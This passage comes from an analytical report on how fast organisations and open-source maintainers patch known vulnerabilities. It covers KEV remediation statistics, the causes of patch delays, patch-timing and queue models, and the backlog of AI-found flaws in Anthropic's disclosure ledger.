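The nine-day median held steady, but the average time from detection to closure fell from 32 days in 2024 to 24 in 2025. Qualys takes this as evidence that owners worked faster than in any earlier year. Part of the fall probably occurs because the average leaves out instances that are still open. An instance from 2022 that took 900 days to close counts toward that year's average, but one from 2025 that will take as long isn't counted yet. This alone tends to make recent years look faster, and the average has fallen every year since 2022, when it was 80 days.

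### Differences between products

An overall figure for KEV flaws combines laptops that a central tool updates overnight with routers that a company can restart only a few times a year. Qualys reported separately on 52 KEV vulnerabilities for which it had full attack histories. These are probably better known than the average KEV flaw, but the time owners took to install the fixes varied enormously from one to another.

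| Flaw | Affected software | Median days to close | Average days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpoolFool | Windows print service | 13 | 62 |
| Spring4Shell | Spring, a framework for building Java applications | 49 | 266 |
| CVE-2023-27532 | Veeam backup software | 116 | 196 |
| CVE-2023-21839 | Oracle WebLogic, which runs business applications | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE | Operating system of Cisco routers and switches | 232 | 263 |
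| ActiveMQ | Program that passes messages between applications | 530 | 459 |

Cisco IOS XE and Spring4Shell have almost the same average time to fix. Nearly all owners were slow to fix the Cisco flaw, and it took almost eight months to close half the instances. Owners closed half the Spring4Shell instances within seven weeks but took much longer over the rest. The slower half must have averaged at least 483 days, because the faster half averaged no more than 49 and the two together averaged 266. The same calculation gives a minimum of 294 days for the Cisco flaw. Spring4Shell's wider spread is what one would expect from a framework that developers build into other applications, where some copies are easy to find and others are not.

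So a remedy that suits one product may do little for another. Owners of Cisco routers would benefit if ordinary updates were less disruptive. For Spring4Shell, ordinary updates already went fairly well, so finding forgotten copies of the vulnerable software would help more.

Owners usually patch desktop and laptop software much faster. Qualys reports a median consistently below 14 days for this group, even for flaws with more than 12 million instances, and credits automated patching. "Consistently" is too strong, because its own case study of Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, puts the halfway point at 23 days. The average organisation took 137 days from disclosure to patch a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, and about 15% of vulnerable systems were still unpatched after a year.

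*Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by the rival scanning company Tenable, reports that in nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines had not been fixed. Development tools did worst, followed by software that runs virtual machines and then by tools for managing computers remotely. This seems to conflict with the Qualys survival curve, on which only 9% of instances are still open after a year. The most likely explanation is weighting. Tenable averaged percentages by category, so a developer tool with a few thousand users can count as much as Windows, while the Qualys total consists largely of whatever is installed on the most machines. If so, the 9% mostly reflects software that is easy to update in bulk and is a poor guide to how quickly specialised products are fixed.

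Measurements of how long owners take to patch the same flaws can differ widely. Verizon singled out 17 edge-device vulnerabilities in its 2025 edition, and the median time to fully fix them was 32 days. Scott Caveza of Tenable told Infosecurity Magazine that the average time to patch them in Tenable's data was 209 days. Much of the difference could come from some very slow fixes, which raise an average more than a median, and the two firms may also have measured different customers.

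All these organisations have someone scanning their machines for flaws, which puts them ahead of many others. Households and most small shops have no scanner and are missing from this data. Their phones and browsers may well get fixes sooner than a bank's servers, because the vendor installs them automatically, but their routers probably get them later.

### Whether patching has reached a speed limit

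Several people have concluded from this data that owners can't patch any faster. Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, said at its launch, "We have reached the speed of light", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The Verizon team was more cautious in the report, writing that the data "might be an initial measurement" of a theoretical limit, because organisations "at their very best" fix only 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection (quoted in runZero, 2026).

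The share of vulnerability instances still open seven days after detection has hardly changed, even though owners had bought new tools and regulators had added pressure. It was 62% in 2022, then 64%, 58% and 60% in the following years.

But the 30% to 40% is the pooled result for all the organisations in the data, so some of them must do better. Abbasi describes a minority that consistently does. A stable average may show only that the typical company hasn't changed its habits, not that nobody could go faster. The differences between products also suggest that faster fixes are possible. Owners can close half the instances of a Windows flaw in 13 days, so the 232 days for Cisco routers reflect the way companies run routers, which they could change.

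It is also unclear what kind of limit this would be. The 2025 results fall between what we would expect if owners could handle only a fixed number of installations and what we would expect from a pure delay. Instances rose 78% from 2024 to 2025, and the share closed in the first week fell from about 42% to 40%. With a fixed number of installations, that share would have fallen to about 23%. By day 28 after listing, owners had closed 343 million instances in the 2025 data, up 59% from 216 million the year before. With a pure delay, the shares would have stayed constant, so closures would also have risen 78%.

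The number of instances closed is also a poor measure of work. A technician who approves one update for 10,000 laptops closes 10,000 instances, while a single router may take a team a whole night. The number of instances can therefore grow much faster than the labour needed to close them. The later part of the curve may reflect labour better, since the easy machines have been patched by then. The share of instances still open at day 91 rose from 14.6% to 20.6%, which suggests that difficult cases did take longer to fix as volume grew.

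Some of the apparent slowdown in 2025 happened before CISA added the flaws to its KEV list, which is when the count starts. The share of instances open at day 7 rose by eight points, but about five of those points were already there on day 0. Owners had closed 12.1% of instances before listing, down from 16.6%. Qualys attributes these early closures to owners who recognised the danger before CISA did. Many were probably routine, because anyone who installs every monthly update will close some flaws before CISA lists them. If attackers and CISA now move sooner after a patch comes out, owners have less time before listing and will look slower even if they install patches as quickly as before.

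Qualys has a commercial interest in the pessimistic reading. Its publication recommends replacing manual patching with an automated system of the kind Qualys sells, and Abbasi maintains that no gradual investment in staff, tools or processes can close the gap. The counts are useful whoever collected them, but Qualys's interest is a reason to be wary of concluding that the old model is finished because the share got worse in one year. Verizon, working partly from the same data, calls for "Refinement, not revolution". Pinto advises limiting what an attacker can reach, for example by dividing a network into separate parts, and Verizon's report stresses choosing the right flaws to patch first.

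All of this data also predates the AI models of 2026. The observations Verizon used ended in the autumn of 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The surge in disclosures therefore can't have caused the decline of 2025. Owners were already falling behind on the flaws they had the strongest reasons to fix before the surge began.

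## Why owners delay

One of the most detailed records of why patches are delayed comes from an Australian state health agency. The agency had hired an American multinational to patch the operating systems on its 1,500 servers, and staff from both organisations met every two weeks to review a shared list of tasks. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) analysed more than four years of this list and sat in on 66 of the meetings for *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*.

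Of the 232 tasks the teams had closed, 132 had taken longer than the four weeks the agency allowed between a patch's release and its installation. The list may leave out installations that went smoothly, so it can't show what share of all patches were late, but it is better evidence of why they were late. Dissanayake and colleagues counted 417 causes across the late tasks, or about three per task. Poor coordination accounted for 24.9% of these causes, and waiting for someone to supply information or a fix for another 16.8%. Over half the delays happened during installation.

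One task from June 2018, replacing outdated versions of Internet Explorer on a group of servers, was supposed to take a week but took 11 months. In October 2018 the teams were still waiting for confirmation that the agency had approved the price, and for a list of the servers that needed the upgrade.

### Finding the machines and the people responsible

The health agency had no shared, up-to-date record of its servers, so teams had to ask each other for details and wait for answers. Staff sometimes didn't know whom to contact about an error, or who was handling a task theirs depended on. Some requests got lost in email.

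The same problems contributed to the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Attackers stole data on 147 million people through a flaw in Struts, a framework for building web applications. The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes Struts, had released a fix on 7 March, the day it announced the flaw, and later blamed the breach on Equifax's failure to install it in time. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) reports that Equifax had not worked out what systems it owned and relied on individual developers to find out about flaws and patches. Its chief information officer described patching as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him.

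Even a company with a good list of its machines may not know what components the software on them contains. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. A fix was available within two days, but affected companies took more than six months on average to close the flaw, according to Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter (2026), in *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9*. They attribute the delay to the number of products that contained OpenSSL and the lack of tools for detecting it. As with the Brotli decoder, an owner who finds a copy inside another product often has to wait for that product's supplier to update it.

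### Downtime and testing

Many patches take effect only after a restart, which can interrupt a hospital's use of the machine. The health agency usually had a four-hour window for each installation, but some patches needed several restarts and didn't fit. Hospitals had to approve the interruption and often asked to postpone it. In May 2019 the teams proposed moving one server's window because a simultaneous backup was slowing the installation, and five weeks later they still had no answer.

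Scheduling rules also delay patches. The agency allowed no changes to some systems between 15 November and 3 December 2019, so patches due in that period had to wait. Moving installations outside the standard windows took the contractor 15 to 20 hours a month, because its staff had to redo the schedules by hand. The TXOne survey showed that worry about downtime also delays patching in factories.

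Testing caused fewer of the health agency's delays than installation did, but the delays it caused were among the longest, averaging 3.6 months. Some systems had no test copy, so staff first tried a patch on machines in daily use. Nurse cites guidance from NHS Digital, then the technology body of England's health service, that patching medical devices can take three months after a patch becomes available.

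Sometimes there is no patch to test because the vendor no longer supports the product. The health agency ran critical medical services on old, unsupported software. It could either replace the software, which was expensive and risky, or pay the vendor for extended support. Resolving these cases sometimes took several months. Owners can't always add protective software to an unpatchable machine either. Nurse notes that doing so can void the vendor's warranty or support agreement.

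### Patches that break things

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, including at hospitals, airlines and banks. The American Hospital Association told members in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) that the outage was not malicious. Researchers later estimated that it had disrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals. Patients used 239 of the 1,098 services they identified, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Nurse cites an estimate that the outage cost $5.4 billion in the US alone.

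CrowdStrike's update contained new content for its security software and did not fix a vulnerability, so the outage is weak evidence of how often patches fail. But it shows how much damage a vendor can do by sending a faulty update to a huge number of machines at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small group of customers first, most of the others would probably have avoided the outage.

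Smaller failures are more common. Staff at the Australian agency sometimes spent a long time looking for the cause of an error before discovering that the patch was faulty, and then had to wait for the vendor to correct it. In a survey Nurse cites, over half of the professionals thought a badly executed patch posed a greater risk of instability than a data breach did.

### When waiting is the better choice

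An owner who has seen a patch fail may prefer to let other people try the next one first. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, argue that this can be a rational choice. As others install a patch and report problems, the risk that an apparently good patch is faulty falls. Meanwhile, the risk of an attack rises as exploits spread. Their advice is to install the patch on the first day t when

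p_fail(t) × R + A ≤ p_breach(t) × B

Here A is the cost of applying the patch, p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty, and R is the cost of recovering if it is. The chance that leaving the flaw open leads to a break-in is p_breach, and B is the cost of recovering from the break-in. If A is close to zero, the rule becomes p_fail(t) ≤ p_breach(t) × B/R, which depends on the two recovery costs only through their ratio.

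To estimate p_fail, the probability that a patch is faulty, Beattie and colleagues checked 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Of the 112 that had patches, vendors later revised or withdrew 20 (18%). Half of these faults came to light within 17.5 days, but the last took 500. Adam Shostack, a co-author, wrote in 2004 that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that worked, so they may well think the risk is higher than it is.

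The team had no usable data on p_breach, which varies from site to site, so it recommended patching after either 10 or 30 days, when the discovery of faults slowed noticeably. The team acknowledged that those dates could easily be due to chance, since the sample included only 20 faulty patches. Vendors also test and distribute software differently now, so the 18% figure may no longer hold.

The model is still useful for seeing what happens when attackers speed up. Suppose a faulty patch and a break-in would each cost an owner $10,000, and applying the patch is free. The chance that the patch is faulty starts at 18% and halves every 18 days, roughly in line with the 2002 data. The chance that the owner has had a break-in starts at zero and rises by a fixed amount each day.

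| Daily rise in the chance of a break-in | Day the two risks cross | Day with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 percentage points | 27 | 26 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 18 | 8 |
| 1 percentage point | 12 | 0 (on release) |

Each time attacks become twice as fast, the crossing point moves forward by about a third. Doubling the cost of a break-in has the same effect.

The last column shows that the crossing point isn't necessarily the cheapest day to patch. Waiting another day makes sense only if it reduces the patch risk by more than it increases the attack risk. In this example, the patch risk falls by about 0.7 points on the first day and by less on each day after that. If the attack risk rises by one point a day, each day of waiting increases the expected loss. An owner who installs the patch on release has an expected loss of $1,800, and one who waits for the crossing on day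 12 has an expected loss of about $2,330. So owners who follow the crossing rule may wait too long when attackers are fast.

*Software Updates Strategies* (2022) compares different update policies against real campaigns by skilled attack groups between 2008 and 2020. Owners who took up to a month to update had about five times the odds of being compromised as owners who updated immediately. But with that delay, installing every release was no longer clearly better than following a planned schedule. Owners who waited for a CVE to be published before updating also had about an eighth as many updates to install as those who installed every release. Installing everything may therefore be a lot of work for little extra safety if an owner can't update very quickly.

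Some patches may not be worth installing. If testing and applying a patch costs $100, and the flaw it fixes has a 0.5% chance of ever leading to a $10,000 break-in, ignoring the flaw has an expected cost of $50. Attackers never use most flaws, so many patches could look like this to an owner, but it is hard to tell in advance which patches are worth installing.

### What a flood of patches does to the calculation

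Suppose a team receives 40 patches a month and spends four hours testing each, for a total of 160 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If the number of patches doubles, the team needs 320 hours. Without a second person, it has to test each patch for half as long or postpone half of them. If 18% of patches are faulty, the number of faulty ones rises from about seven a month to about 14, and a team that stops testing will install them all.

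A faster stream of discoveries can also change the best time to install each patch. While the team has time to spare, the burden of applying one patch doesn't depend on how many others there are. Once the team is fully occupied, testing one patch means postponing another, so A in the formula rises and the best time to install comes later. Sensible owners could therefore wait longer to install each patch, even as faster attacks give them a reason to hurry.

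The team also has to choose what to test first. In an industry survey that Nurse cites, 72% of respondents said they had left patches uninstalled because it was hard to decide which ones mattered most. In Faghani's model, prioritisation gets worse once new findings exceed the team's capacity to assess them. With his sensitivity parameter set to 1, a team with twice as many findings as it can assess prioritises half as well. Nobody has measured this parameter, so the model shows only how an overload could delay urgent fixes along with trivial ones.

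Vendors can save owners some work by combining many fixes in one release. But there is evidence that this slows down the urgent ones.

### How slowly organisations update in practice

*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) followed more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018. Many websites reveal the name and version of their server software, and the study used the Internet Archive's records of this information. It concentrated on Apache, a popular free web server. In an average month, 57% of the organisations were running a version with a severe known flaw even though a secure version was available. An earlier draft, *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (2023), reported that nearly 76% had left such an update uninstalled for at least six months.

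Version numbers can make servers look more exposed than they are, because some Linux distributors add security fixes to an old version without changing its number. Even so, these organisations would look prompt only if many such fixes had gone uncounted.

Some of the results fit the idea that owners weigh the drawbacks of updating. Organisations whose websites ran on the large cloud platforms were 11% to 20% less likely to have a severe flaw they could have fixed, according to NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary of the study. Owners updated sooner when a release fixed more severe flaws. They updated more slowly when it also fixed minor flaws or changed features, and took longer to install major versions than small ones. So if AI tools fill each release with fixes for minor flaws, owners may take longer to install the fixes for severe flaws in the same release.

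But the costs and benefits that Murciano-Goroff and colleagues could observe explained little of the variation. Busy websites, which presumably have more to lose, were more likely than quiet ones to have severe flaws that could be fixed. Working in finance, healthcare or government made no consistent difference, and neither did a recent data breach in the same industry or state. Persistent differences between organisations mattered more, with some updating routinely and others hardly paying attention. Many owners probably delay out of habit rather than calculation.

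### Costs that fall on other people

Even a careful owner's choice can be bad for everyone else. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice to wait would work much less well if everyone followed it, because waiting is safe only if others install the patch early and report its faults.

Attackers also use compromised machines against third parties, to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Malicious programs called worms spread from one unpatched machine to the next. In 2001 the Code Red worm infected nearly 360,000 servers about three weeks after Microsoft had released a patch, according to *Designing User Incentives For Cybersecurity* in Communications of the ACM. In 2017 the WannaCry worm struck more than 200,000 computers two months after the release of a patch for the flaw it used. A month later the NotPetya worm still spread through the same flaw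 and cost the shipping company Maersk between $200 million and $300 million.

In *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, August, Dao and Kim (2018) model an unpatched owner's chance of being hit by a spreading attack as π × u, where π is the chance that such an attack appears and u is the share of users who haven't patched. Patching costs about $1,000 per server, according to studies from the 2000s that they cite.

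Suppose that 1,000 owners have one server each and that 600 of them have not patched. There is a 50% chance of an attack, which would hit each unpatched server with probability u, the share of servers that are unpatched (here 0.6). An owner whose server is hit loses $2,000, so each unpatched owner has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $600. Patching costs $1,000, so each is better off not patching. But if one of them did patch, u would fall by 0.001 and the expected loss of each of the other 599 would fall by $1. Patching would cost that owner $400 more than it saved, but it would save the others $599 in total. The group would gain $199, but no single owner has a financial reason to patch.

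*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) compared four responses to this problem: letting users decide whether to patch, making patches mandatory, paying users a rebate for patching, and taxing the use of the software. For commercial software, a rebate worked best when both the security risk and the cost of patching were high. Otherwise, it was best to leave the decision to users. For free software, a tax was usually best. Mandatory patching was never the best option, partly because some users get so little value from a program that maintaining it isn't worth the cost, even after counting the harm to others.

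### What more staff or AI could change

More labour would help most with searching and testing. An AI system could search a company's machines for forgotten copies of a library, write tests for applications that have none, and work out which patches need a restart. It could also take over the rescheduling that the Australian contractor did by hand. Its work would still need checking, since the scanning tools at the health agency missed some flaws and its patching tools skipped some patches. A better search would have helped with Heartbleed, at least where owners could update the library themselves.

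Many small firms have no security staff, but they aren't always slow to install patches. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Slow patching leaves SMB endpoints exposed for weeks* (2026) reported a median of 7.7 days for Microsoft patches at small and midsize firms, using data from Acronis, which sells software for managing such firms' computers. Installation may take little work where nobody has to negotiate a maintenance window.

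Coordination would be harder to speed up. AI could send reminders and keep the list of servers current, but someone with authority still has to approve a price or interrupt a hospital's service. Adding people could slow coordination further if each new team has to give its approval. Equifax needed a manager responsible for patching more than it needed extra staff.

A single server is unavailable while it restarts, and neither staff nor AI can change that. The health agency avoided this downtime for some services by running a backup server during the restart, which requires spare equipment and an application that can switch between machines. When a vendor has stopped supporting a product, the obstacles are also mainly money and control. AI might be able to write a fix for old software, but the owner may lack the source code, or may lose a warranty or safety certification by changing the software.

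Cheaper patching would also reduce the harm to others, but only up to a point. If AI cut the cost in the example from $1,000 to $400 per server, about 200 of the 600 unpatched owners would find it worth patching. The other 400 would then each have an expected loss of $400, no more than the cost of the patch, so they would have no reason of their own to install it.

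## How backlogs form when reports outrun fixes

A flaw stays in the maintainers' backlog until they write a patch, and owners have nothing to install before then. The length of that backlog is hard to predict because each flaw found leaves one fewer to find, while developers keep adding new ones.

### A model of the queue

The model Faghani published in June 2026 tracks flaws from when developers create them to when someone fixes them. It describes a company repairing its own systems, but the same equations apply to a group of maintainers who receive reports about one program.

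The model starts with U latent flaws, which are in the software but which nobody has found yet. People find a fraction λ of them each month. AI multiplies this rate by k, so k is 5 if AI makes discovery five times as fast. Only a share θ of the finds need action, because the others turn out to be invalid or harmless. New work therefore arrives each month at the rate

a = θ × k × λ × U

The staff can fix at most μ flaws a month. When a is larger than μ, the backlog grows by a − μ each month. When a is smaller, the backlog shrinks until it is gone. The latent stock changes as well:

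monthly change in U = η − kλU − χ

Here η is the number of new flaws that developers introduce each month, kλU is the number people find, and χ is the number that disappear without anyone reporting them, for example when a developer deletes an old feature.

Over a short period, in which U hardly changes, the backlog stays under control as long as a is below μ. The largest speed-up the staff can cope with is therefore

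critical k = μ / (θ × λ × U)

A hypothetical program has 1,000 latent flaws, and people find 2% of them a month. Half of the flaws they find need action, and the maintainers can fix 25 a month. Before AI, people find 20 flaws in the first month, 10 of which need action, so the maintainers have time to spare. The critical k, the speedup in discovery beyond which a backlog starts to form, is 25 / (0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000) = 2.5.

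Now suppose AI makes discovery five times as fast. People start by finding 100 flaws a month, and the 50 that need action are twice what the maintainers can handle. But the latent stock is shrinking quickly. If developers add no new flaws, the incoming work falls to 25 a month after about seven months. The backlog peaks at that point, at about 77 flaws, and the maintainers clear it after about 16 months. (This assumes that they work at full capacity from the first day. In Faghani's version they work more slowly while the queue is short, which would put the peak at about 85.)

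Every flaw in that backlog was in the software before anyone found it. After 16 months at the higher speed, the maintainers have fixed about 400 of the 500 flaws that need action. At the old speed, they would have fixed about 137 and had no backlog. So a backlog does harm only if a known flaw is more dangerous than an unknown one. A known flaw could be more dangerous because someone might leak the report or publish it when a deadline passes.

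Finding flaws even faster raises the peak without making the surge much longer. At k = 10 the backlog reaches about 200, but the maintainers clear it after about 20 months. It can never take much longer than that, because fixing all 500 flaws at 25 a month takes 20 months.

### Backlogs that pass and backlogs that stay

Most software is never finished, so suppose developers also introduce 60 new flaws a month. In the long run people will find 60 a month too, because if they found fewer, the number of undiscovered flaws would grow and flaws would become easier to find. Half of the 60 need action, but maintainers can fix only 25 a month. The backlog therefore grows by about five a month indefinitely, whatever the value of k.

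The speed of discovery still affects when the backlog starts growing. At the old speed, the latent stock would have to grow from 1,000 to 2,500 before incoming work exceeded 25 a month, which would take almost six years. At k = 5, it starts growing immediately.

The table shows the backlog at k = 5 for three rates of new flaws.

| New flaws a month | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 60 months |
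|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 63 | 150 | 153 | 0 |
| 60 | 67 | 200 | 302 | 500 |

With 40 new flaws a month, only 20 a month need action in the long run, so the backlog is temporary. But the maintainers can spare only five fixes a month for the old work, so clearing it takes five years. After three months, the three backlogs are almost the same size, so someone watching the first months of a surge could not tell from a backlog's size whether it would be temporary.

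The permanent backlog in this example would become temporary only if the maintainers fixed more than 30 flaws a month or the developers introduced fewer than 50. Finding flaws faster changes neither rate, unless developers find them in new code before they release it.

Faghani has not fitted the model to data from any real organisation and describes the results as qualitative. The model also leaves out the time staff spend on false reports, since its equations count only the time spent on finds that need action.

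One of Faghani's conclusions also fits poorly with his results. He simulated break-ins spreading through 260 connected systems, with vulnerabilities discovered eight times as fast as before. In one scenario he doubled the staff's fixing capacity. In another he used segmentation, which divides a network to make it harder for an intruder to move between parts, weakening the connections by 60%. Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can limit the spread better than faster fixing alone in networks built around a few hubs. Yet in his results for this type of network, the risk score was 0.657 with doubled fixing and 0.828 with segmentation, where lower is better. Doing both gave 0.623. Faster fixing therefore worked better than segmentation in the simulation, although Faghani did not compare the costs of the two measures.

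### Anthropic's public ledger

The most detailed public record of a real backlog covers the flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) counts these flaws on a dashboard at each stage, from suspected flaw to patch. A separate ledger lists each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, but shows only a cryptographic hash and a few facts, such as severity, until it is safe to publish the details. Neither includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own products.

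In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and called the result "a staggering failure". In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 4,866 entries that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Poireault describes this as almost 13% of the 5,276 relevant entries, but it is 92% of them and 13% of everything Anthropic's models had flagged.

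Earlier counts show how the numbers changed. Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists for security specialists, preserves the dashboard's wording from 22 May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the figures for early September.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
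| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of almost three in November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with the dashboard and found that the 217 fixes in the ledger were only some of the 629 that maintainers had released. The ledger may lag because Anthropic's policy has been to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. VulnCheck writes that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months, which is correct for the ledger, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over about the same period. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its products.

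Even the higher count suggests that maintainers are struggling. They patched 324 of these flaws between late May and early September and 208 in the next two months, or roughly 100 a month in both periods. Meanwhile, new reports rose from about 200 a month to about 1,400. More teams were also sharing the work, as the number of projects with at least one report grew from 281 in May to 680 in November. At 100 patches a month, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take almost four years.

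That projection is probably too pessimistic. Maintainers had received many of the autumn's reports only a few weeks earlier, so patches for them could not have appeared yet. Anthropic calls patches "a lagging indicator" for this reason. Some of the reports will also never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check, and according to the dashboard, these may include false positives.

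### Recent reports and overdue ones

A report that is still open may be within its deadline. Anthropic's 90-day deadline applied throughout 2026, so on 2 November only reports sent before 4 August were overdue. The ledger had 2,096 reported and unfixed entries in early September. Of the 4,866 in November, at least 2,770 had been added since then, and most of those were probably well within the deadline. Some may be older than this suggests, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches.

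Other reports are certainly overdue. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) found ten in June that Anthropic had not made public after more than 90 days, and another 168 that would pass 90 days within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were past the deadline and still secret. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and did not say how many such flaws there were.

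In May Anthropic wrote that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw its model had found. Like the scanning companies' medians, this average leaves out unpatched flaws. It was also calculated early, before the slowest repairs could have finished.

Unfixed flaws will soon count as overdue earlier, because deadlines are getting shorter. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Anthropic's reasons are that AI can now help write fixes and that a second party is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so flaws can no longer be expected to stay secret for three months.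 Anthropic can still agree to a longer period for software that is hard to update.

If maintainers can't speed up, a shorter deadline means that Anthropic publishes more flaws before a patch exists. In the example with no new flaws, the backlog peaks at 77 and maintainers fix 25 flaws a month. If they took reports in order of arrival, a flaw reported at the peak would wait about 90 days. The backlog would stay above 25 for about 13 months, and every flaw reported during that time would miss a 30-day deadline. Maintainers can avoid the worst of this by fixing serious flaws first.

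### The queue before the maintainers

Most of the suspected flaws have not reached a maintainer. Between May and November, the number that Anthropic had found but not reported grew from 21,423 to 32,879, even though it was sending reports much faster by November. In June, Garrity calculated that sending out the 23,019 candidates it had then would take 2.4 years at the pace up to that point. Many candidates will turn out to be invalid, so the number of real flaws is lower.

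Six outside security firms check candidate vulnerabilities for Anthropic. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had been through this review. Some of the rest will be flaws that someone had already reported. Anthropic also acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they have not had the capacity to report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

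Part of this queue is deliberate. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports. This protects the maintainers by moving the backlog to Anthropic, where the flaws stay secret but unfixed, and an attacker with a similar model could find them in the meantime.

There is some evidence that other people find the same flaws. By September the ledger contained 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase is evidence that Anthropic's models often find a flaw twice. VulnCheck, which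 had warned that someone else would find and fix flaws that waited too long, treats the increase as further evidence of outside discovery, but the count doesn't include outsiders' findings. Anthropic does report seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figures.

### The maintainers' workload

Small teams of volunteers, who are often not security specialists, maintain many of the projects that Anthropic scans, according to VentureBeat. They also receive reports from many other people. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said the rate of security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The council describes maintainers as close to capacity.

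Curl's experience also shows how much work invalid reports can create. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could see, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine. If curl confirms the remaining nine at the same rate, about a quarter of the 34 reports will describe a real vulnerability.

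Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for true positives does not necessarily contradict this, because it covers only findings that an outside firm has reviewed. It also includes bugs that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the code. A security firm can reasonably call such a bug valid while a maintainer rejects it as a vulnerability. The 94.2% figure greatly overstates θ, the share of finds that need action in Faghani's model.

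Severity ratings create a similar problem. Of the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers classed only 51.3% that way. If nearly every report is marked urgent, the ratings don't help maintainers decide what to fix first, and they have to assess severity themselves.

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its models' findings directly to projects that sign up, without human review. This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the findings. Poireault reported that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The dashboard showed only 3,225 direct reports in November because, Anthropic says, it had stopped counting many that duplicated its other findings and some it had withdrawn. If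 the two counts cover the same reports, maintainers had received well over a thousand that they didn't need.

In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but it leaves out the projects that most need help. Anthropic also argues that AI-written reports have improved enormously since 2025, when most were worthless. Better reports are more useful, but maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance.

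Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports it receives. Anyone can then help check them and spot duplicates, and the maintainers no longer have to manage each one in secret. But attackers can also read about these flaws before a fix exists. For minor flaws, the benefits may well outweigh that risk, as long as the person reporting has judged the severity correctly.

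Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own company also uses AI to search open-source projects, and it checks every finding and supplies proof before contacting a maintainer. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. Its average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports per project from one finder can't easily explain why a much smaller share of Anthropic's were fixed. The comparison is rough, since Cornelißen doesn't say how old the reports were and may have chosen more responsive projects.

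Fixes appear to come much faster when people work on their own code. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said this differed from open-source software because the companies were fixing their own code and did not depend on volunteers to handle reports from strangers.

### Which flaws stay unfixed

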